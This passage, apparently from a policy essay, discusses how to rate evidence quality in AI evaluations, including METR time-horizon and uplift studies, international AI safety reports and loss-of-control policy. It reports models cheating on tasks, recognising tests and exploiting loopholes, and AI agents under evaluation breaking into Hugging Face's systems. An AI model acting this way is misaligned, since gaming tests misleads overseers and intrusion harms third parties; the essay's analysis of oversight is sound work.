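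An evaluator can't earn a high elicitation score just by finding nothing suspicious. A score of 3 requires an active search, and the report should explain what that search could have found. If models get better at hiding their reasoning, scorers need to lower elicitation scores over time, even when testers work as hard as before.

### Who controls the findings

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

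Redactions can leave a reader with a number and little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR responded with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

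Evaluators can lose access by insisting on independence. If METR had refused OpenAI's terms, it could have tested only the public version of the model, and would not have seen the raw reasoning or the reports of internal incidents. Its evaluation might have scored one point higher for independence but one or two lower for elicitation. Averaging the two scores would show only a small loss or none, so readers need to see both.

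### Two evaluations scored

A trial with human participants has different strengths from an automated benchmark. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

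Both groups had an AI, so the trial measures what the newer model adds to the older one, not how much faster either group was than people working alone. In a study of weapons, the relevant comparison might be with people who have only a search engine, and a speed-up over last year's model would be a poor substitute for that comparison.

These are illustrative scores for the two evaluations:

| Criterion | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Uplift trial |
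|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2: self-contained software tasks | 3: people and AI together on a piece of research engineering |
| Elicitation | 3: tuned tools and access to the model's reasoning | 2: only eight hours to get the best out of the model |
| Statistical rigour | 1: 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating | 2: random assignment, but only one task |
| Independence | 2: OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions | 3: METR designed and ran the trial, but needs Anthropic's cooperation for other work |
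| Outcome checks | 1: real research work points to much shorter horizons | 0: no comparison with the pace of a laboratory's research |

Another scorer might give the time horizon a 2 for elicitation because the model reasoned about the test environment. The totals are 9 and 10 out of 20, so averages would make the two evaluations look about equally good, but the separate scores show that they could be improved in different ways. METR could improve the time horizon evaluation by preventing cheating, and the uplift trial by repeating it with other tasks.

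In NUSAP notation, the time horizon becomes:

11 hours of skilled human work, 50% success on self-contained software tasks, June 2026; 5–40 hours [not robust] {2, 3, 1, 2, 1}

The numeral is 11 because the interval is far too wide to justify 11.3. The assessment is METR's verdict in words, which is more informative than an average of 0.45. The spread covers only METR's usual treatment of cheating, so a careful author would print the 71 and the 270 beside it.

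### What a rating adds to a disclosure checklist

Most efforts to improve evaluation reports focus on disclosure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two standards its staff helped write. STREAM lists the information companies should publish to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far it covers chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

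A rating assesses the quality of what a developer reports, whereas a checklist records only whether the developer has published it. For example, a company could honestly report that it used default settings, tried each question once and had no human comparison group. It would satisfy three checklist items but deserve a low score on each. Specialists could see these weaknesses from the disclosures, but a minister probably could not.

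*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94 per cent accuracy. The first randomised its introduction of the system, so it can compare results with and without it, and it records when doctors overrule the AI. The second let doctors use the AI as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital therefore has better grounds for relying on its figure.

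Wilson and colleagues reviewed 21 measures of fairness in hiring software and found that 20 could show how severe a bias was but not how likely it was to occur. Their own example, the ranking of job candidates by language models, drew on about nine million data points. A checklist that asked for the sample size would have made this evidence look strong, but they rated the knowledge as weak using Aven's scheme. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their report card helps readers.

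Ratings depend on disclosure, but they can also discourage it. If a scorer gives a 0 to a company that admits it made no effort at elicitation and a question mark to one that reveals nothing, the company that reveals nothing looks better. A regulator could fix this by adding a separate mark for information that a developer has but won't share, and counting that mark as a 0 unless an outside evaluator has seen the evidence and can vouch for it. METR's table of redacted evidence would fit this rule well.

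One advantage of a checklist is that two officials will usually agree on whether a company has published its sample size, while they may well disagree about whether a test deserves a 2 or a 3 for realism. It would make sense to require the disclosures by rule and have someone outside the company do the scoring.

### Ratings that expire

The most practical objection to these ratings is that AI changes too fast for them to keep up. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40. By November it had reached about a 40-hour work week.

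Tests become outdated as well as scores. METR announced the current suite on 29 January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. The statistical rigour of a time horizon therefore depends on the model as well as the method. GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours fell in a range where METR had plenty of tasks, and might deserve a 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, estimated by the same procedure less than a year later, got a 1. Reusing one rating for "the METR time horizon" would have misled readers by 2026.

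Srivastava and Sah treat this as a normal property of evidence, which they call temporal validity, and argue that organisations should plan to renew their evidence. Renewing a rating takes little time compared with renewing a test. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, whereas the scorers in Weidema's trial took less than ten minutes per data set. Even if scoring an AI evaluation took a whole day, it would add little to the time needed for the test.

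Another problem with the objection is that the number goes out of date quickly. A six-month-old figure for the best model's time horizon is probably too low by a factor of about three. Some of the rating stays accurate for longer. METR warned in 2025 that its tasks were cleaner than real work, and this was still true in November 2026. In an old briefing, "this test overstates what AI does in real jobs" is more useful to a minister than "11 hours".

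A rating should therefore include its date and a condition under which it expires. A time horizon's rating could expire when a model's time horizon exceeds the length above which the tester considers its own suite unreliable, or when the developer releases a successor. The June 2026 rating of GPT-5.6 Sol would have expired by November, when GPT-6 Astra was already on METR's chart.

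## What AI assessment reports now tell policymakers

A minister who wants an overview of AI risk is more likely to read an international assessment than a set of test results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers the abilities, risks and management of general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which has 40 members appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, published its *Preliminary Report* in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel.

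Neither group rates its findings on a defined scale like the IPCC's. They describe the quality of their evidence in other ways that a busy reader can easily miss.

### Words, asterisks and evidence gaps

In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), 75 experts explained that in many cases they would not "put forward confident views" because scientists were still working toward a consensus.

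By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were willing to claim more, and they graded the evidence in ordinary prose. They write that harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity flaws have "robust empirical evidence", while the case for some other risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe the evidence gaps for each risk. On biological weapons, they explain that few researchers have measured how AI affects real weapons work, because such studies are expensive and legally risky.

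These passages serve much the same purpose as the IPCC's traceable accounts, but the executive summary does not refer to them, and the glossary has no entry for confidence or likelihood. The word "likely" often appears without a probability. A reader who knows climate reports may take it to mean at least 66 per cent, but Bengio and colleagues do not define it that way.

The most systematic mark of evidence quality in AI assessment reports is an asterisk on some reference numbers. It means that an AI company published the source, or that more than half of its authors work for one. The asterisk is a pedigree score with one criterion, independence, and two possible values. It is useful, for example, when a report claims that AI helps people much more than the internet does with tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon. The trial behind that claim has an asterisk because Anthropic reported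 it in its own documentation. Earlier trials had found little or no effect.

An asterisk can't show which way a source might be biased, though. A company's finding that its product could help someone make a weapon reflects badly on the company, so it may deserve more trust than a company's finding that its product is safe.

### Seven gaps at the end of a report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its findings as short, referenced points without rating the evidence, so findings of very different quality look alike. The panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, in which an ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later test. It also states that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65 per cent, without explaining how this was measured.

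Near the end, the panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw "confident scientific conclusions". They have different problems:

| Area | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Productivity across the economy | Agreement: forecasts rest on different assumptions |
| Jobs | A clear conclusion from studies that point different ways |
| Chemical and biological misuse | The size of the risk: studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed, but not by how much overall |
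| Energy, water and other resources | Standard ways to measure and report use |
| The global supply chain for AI | Investigation of its full effects |
| Whether governance works | Evidence of real-world results |
| Effects on people and societies | Long-term data: most studies are snapshots |

Governments could fix the fourth gap by agreeing on a reporting standard, but another forecast would do little to fix the first. The panel's single phrase doesn't distinguish between the gaps, and neither would a row of "low confidence" ratings.

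The list is also far from the findings it qualifies. The chapter on the economy starts on page 33 and the list on page 45. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* had the full text in English and French, but only the executive summary in all six official UN languages. The summary leaves out the list, so someone who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish would not have seen it.

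Having to rate evidence can also make authors check their own reasoning. The panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries that found no overall effect, alongside others that found losses among young workers. The difference may therefore be between age groups rather than countries. An author who had to label the claim "limited evidence" or "robust evidence" might have noticed that it compares two groups of workers as well as two countries.

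### Two meanings of losing control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an AI agent.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that three dangerous conditions researchers had warned about were all present in the incident: a system whose goals conflict with what people intend, enough ability to act on those goals, and surroundings that give it the chance.

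Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose such risks. The two statements differ partly because they define loss of control differently, though a minister who compared them might conclude that the scientists had changed their minds or been wrong. In February, loss of control meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas in September it meant that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An agent that Hugging Face managed to contain could meet the September definition but not the February one.

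The clarity column in a pedigree matrix for expert probabilities might have revealed this, because a scorer has to ask what event the claim is about. A confidence rating on each statement would not have revealed it.

### How developers describe risk

AI companies publish their own assessments, each with its own vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues describe three from 2025 on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI treated two of its systems as "High capability" and added safeguards as a "precautionary approach", although it had no "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could not rule out that more testing would show a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an "early warning alert". Officials can't directly compare these labels, which all describe the model or its safeguards. The quality of the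 evidence appears only in the surrounding sentences.

The tests that support a label can also become less trustworthy while the label stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often and exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Suppose a developer rates the risk from two successive models as "low", but the second model notices far more often that it is being tested. The second rating then rests on weaker evidence, so "low risk, on weaker evidence than before" would be a fairer description.

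The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious harms, but they may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a range of numbers. They also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that their tests did not draw out a model's full ability. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

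A margin has one advantage over a label because doubt automatically leads to stricter treatment. But the company sets the margin, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how much the company allowed for weak evidence.

### One forecast in four formats

One of the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues print concerns AI speeding up its own development. In a pilot study, forecasters gave the probability that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances, like those between 2018 and 2024, into two. The median was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. This is how the finding might look with ratings:

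| Format | What the minister would read |
|---|---|
| IPCC style, strict | AI could compress six years of progress into two (*limited evidence, low agreement*) |
| IPCC style, lenient | AI is *unlikely* to compress six years of progress into two (*low confidence*) |
| Pedigree line | 20% chance of six years' progress in two, AI experts' median, spread not given [earlier forecasts of AI ran low] {2, 1, ?, ?, ?} |
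| Plain words | One pilot study put the chance at 20 per cent among AI experts and 8 per cent among skilled generalists. Forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress before. |

The strict version follows the IPCC's rules and removes the only number the minister had. The lenient version keeps a probability term, "unlikely", which covers both medians, but many readers would ignore an event described as unlikely with low confidence.

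The pedigree scores use the same five criteria as the extinction forecast: clarity of the event, track record, reasoning, independence and stability under rewording. Clarity gets a 2 because there is no agreed unit for a year of AI progress. Track record gets a 1 because in the 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI results that followed. The question marks mean that a scorer with only the international report cannot tell how the forecasters reasoned, whether they conferred, or whether anyone tried another wording. Filling them in would require reading the pilot study. Writing the line also makes it clear that the 20 per cent comes without a range, which is easy to miss in the prose.

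Bengio and colleagues also report, perhaps most usefully, that the estimate rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' was already higher. METR's latest horizon is about a work week, and at its current doubling time of 3.6 months it would reach a month of work in roughly seven months. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so AI systems could take longer to meet the condition in these scenarios. Still, the condition gives a minister something to watch for, which none of the four formats does.

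### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say they write for policymakers who face an evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, and evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may choose a rule that doesn't work or does harm, while one that waits for firm evidence may act too late to prevent damage.

Bengio and colleagues give two examples of AI progress undermining what policymakers rely on. Some governments decide which AI models need special scrutiny by how much computing power their developers used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which these rules don't count. Most early trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons found no significant help, but improvements in the models quickly made those trials out of date.

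We can calculate the cost of waiting in the earlier example, where a £150 million safeguard would prevent a £1 billion loss and the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent. A study that instantly revealed the true chance would be worth up to £20 million. Now suppose the study takes two years, the risk is spread evenly over ten years, and the country has no protection while it waits.

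- If the true chance is 19 per cent, the expected loss during the wait is £38 million. The safeguard then costs £150 million, for a total of £188 million.
- If the true chance is 1 per cent, the minister never buys the safeguard, and the expected loss is £10 million.

The average cost is £99 million and doing nothing costs £100 million, so waiting has used up all but £1 million of the study's value.

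A temporary measure can recover some of it. If £15 million paid for full protection during the two years, the average total would fall to £94 million. The evidence dilemma is hardest when a government must choose between a permanent rule and nothing, so having a cheap, reversible measure to use in the meantime makes it easier.

### "Low confidence" as an excuse

Critics of ratings can reasonably fear that officials will treat "low confidence" as permission to do nothing, much as people in Schneider and colleagues' experiments viewed eye protection less favorably when they saw a "low quality" label. Companies that oppose a rule would also quote the "low confidence" rating.

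Report writers can state outright Keynes's point that weak evidence of danger is equally weak evidence of safety. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did so in September. Its brief does not predict a severe loss of control, "nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence" that AI systems will stay controllable. A rating could likewise always cover both possibilities, as in "low confidence that the system is dangerous, and low confidence that it is safe".

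The developers' decisions in 2025 are better evidence, because they show that doubt can lead to action. OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards without proof of danger, because they could not rule it out. Their rules required evidence of safety, so weaker evidence led to more protection.

This works only if someone has settled the burden of proof beforehand. Nobody can rule out every danger, so a rule that any doubt could trigger would also stop harmless products. The calculation above suggests a compromise in which weak evidence of a severe harm justifies cheap, temporary measures, while permanent or expensive ones need stronger evidence.

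### Ratings that dignify guesses

Conversely, a rating might make a guess look like science. A number followed by {2, 1, 2, 2, 2} resembles a laboratory result, and an official might think a panel has verified the figure when it has only described how little anyone could check.

Leaving the quality rating off a guess doesn't make it seem more tentative, because the bare number already has authority. Bengio and colleagues' 20 per cent appears in a report that governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped to write, and readers seem to trust unlabelled evidence about as much as evidence labelled "high quality".

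Readers can still mistake averages and bare rows of scores for measurements. Printing the reason for the lowest score avoids most of this problem, since readers are unlikely to mistake "these forecasters have no record on questions like this" for a measurement. If a scorer has to put a question mark in every column, the report should leave the number out and say that nobody knows.

### The case against copying the IPCC

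The IPCC's scales are the obvious model for an AI panel, and several of their features would transfer badly.

Evidence ratings work best on a large literature. If a panel applied them to AI, "limited evidence" would appear beside most of the important findings, and readers couldn't use the label to tell which of those findings were weaker. The sources also overlap more than they seem to. Several studies that use the same benchmarks on the same few models count as one line of evidence or not much more.

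The IPCC also takes years to revise its assessments. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and calculated that, if the trend continued, AI systems would complete software projects several hours long, with an 80 per cent success rate, by 2027 or 2028. At the time, the best systems could complete half-hour projects at that rate. By November 2026, the best systems could complete projects of about 40 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, which implies perhaps eight hours at 80 per cent. A "medium confidence" rating on that projection would have been out of date before an IPCC chapter team finished its second draft.

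The IPCC's line-by-line approval has let delegates use its rating terms to contest findings. The findings of the UN's AI panel are not subject to UN review or approval. With so much money and national rivalry involved in AI, a panel that accepted line-by-line approval to gain the IPCC's prestige would probably regret it.

The parts most worth borrowing are the separate grades for evidence and agreement and the requirement to write a traceable account. These would fit the passages on evidence gaps that Bengio and colleagues already write. Merging the two grades into one confidence level is not worth borrowing, because a funder needs to know whether studies are few or in conflict.

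### What adoption would need

People who score the evidence should have no stake in the scores. The panel observes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own AI systems, whereas outsiders assess medicines and aircraft. Assessment reports have a milder form of this problem. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which produced the ransomware model, led a chapter of the international report and would have to step aside if the report graded that model. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on drafts, which may well have improved the text, but they should not grade their own companies' evidence.

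Scorers also need to see the evidence. According to the panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies use more capable systems internally than those they sell. Scorers who can't see the evidence can only enter question marks instead of scores. METR's practice of listing the redacted evidence it saw would be a good minimum.

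Speed is the requirement closest to being met. The UN panel's brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the panel plans more briefs between its annual reports. The next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. Ratings could go into the briefs first. Each brief covers one subject, so a few scorers could finish the ratings in days, and a brief is a better place than an annual report to withdraw a rating that has expired.

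Someone also has to decide beforehand what each rating sets in motion. The Institute for Security and Technology has the beginnings of such a scheme for loss of control. It separates patterns that would be worrying if anyone observed them from "indications", which are documented evidence that they are happening, and it has warning levels that run from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of control. A government could attach steps to a scheme like this, for example:

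| Evidence | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fund a study | Fund a study, add a temporary safeguard and set a review date |
| Strong | Ordinary regulation | Permanent safeguards or a ban |

The review date matters most in the top right corner, because without one a temporary safeguard becomes a permanent rule based on poor evidence, which is one of the dangers in the evidence dilemma. A review date would also give a company that wanted the safeguard lifted a reason to produce better evidence and let outsiders grade it. At present, a company loses very little by keeping its evidence to itself.
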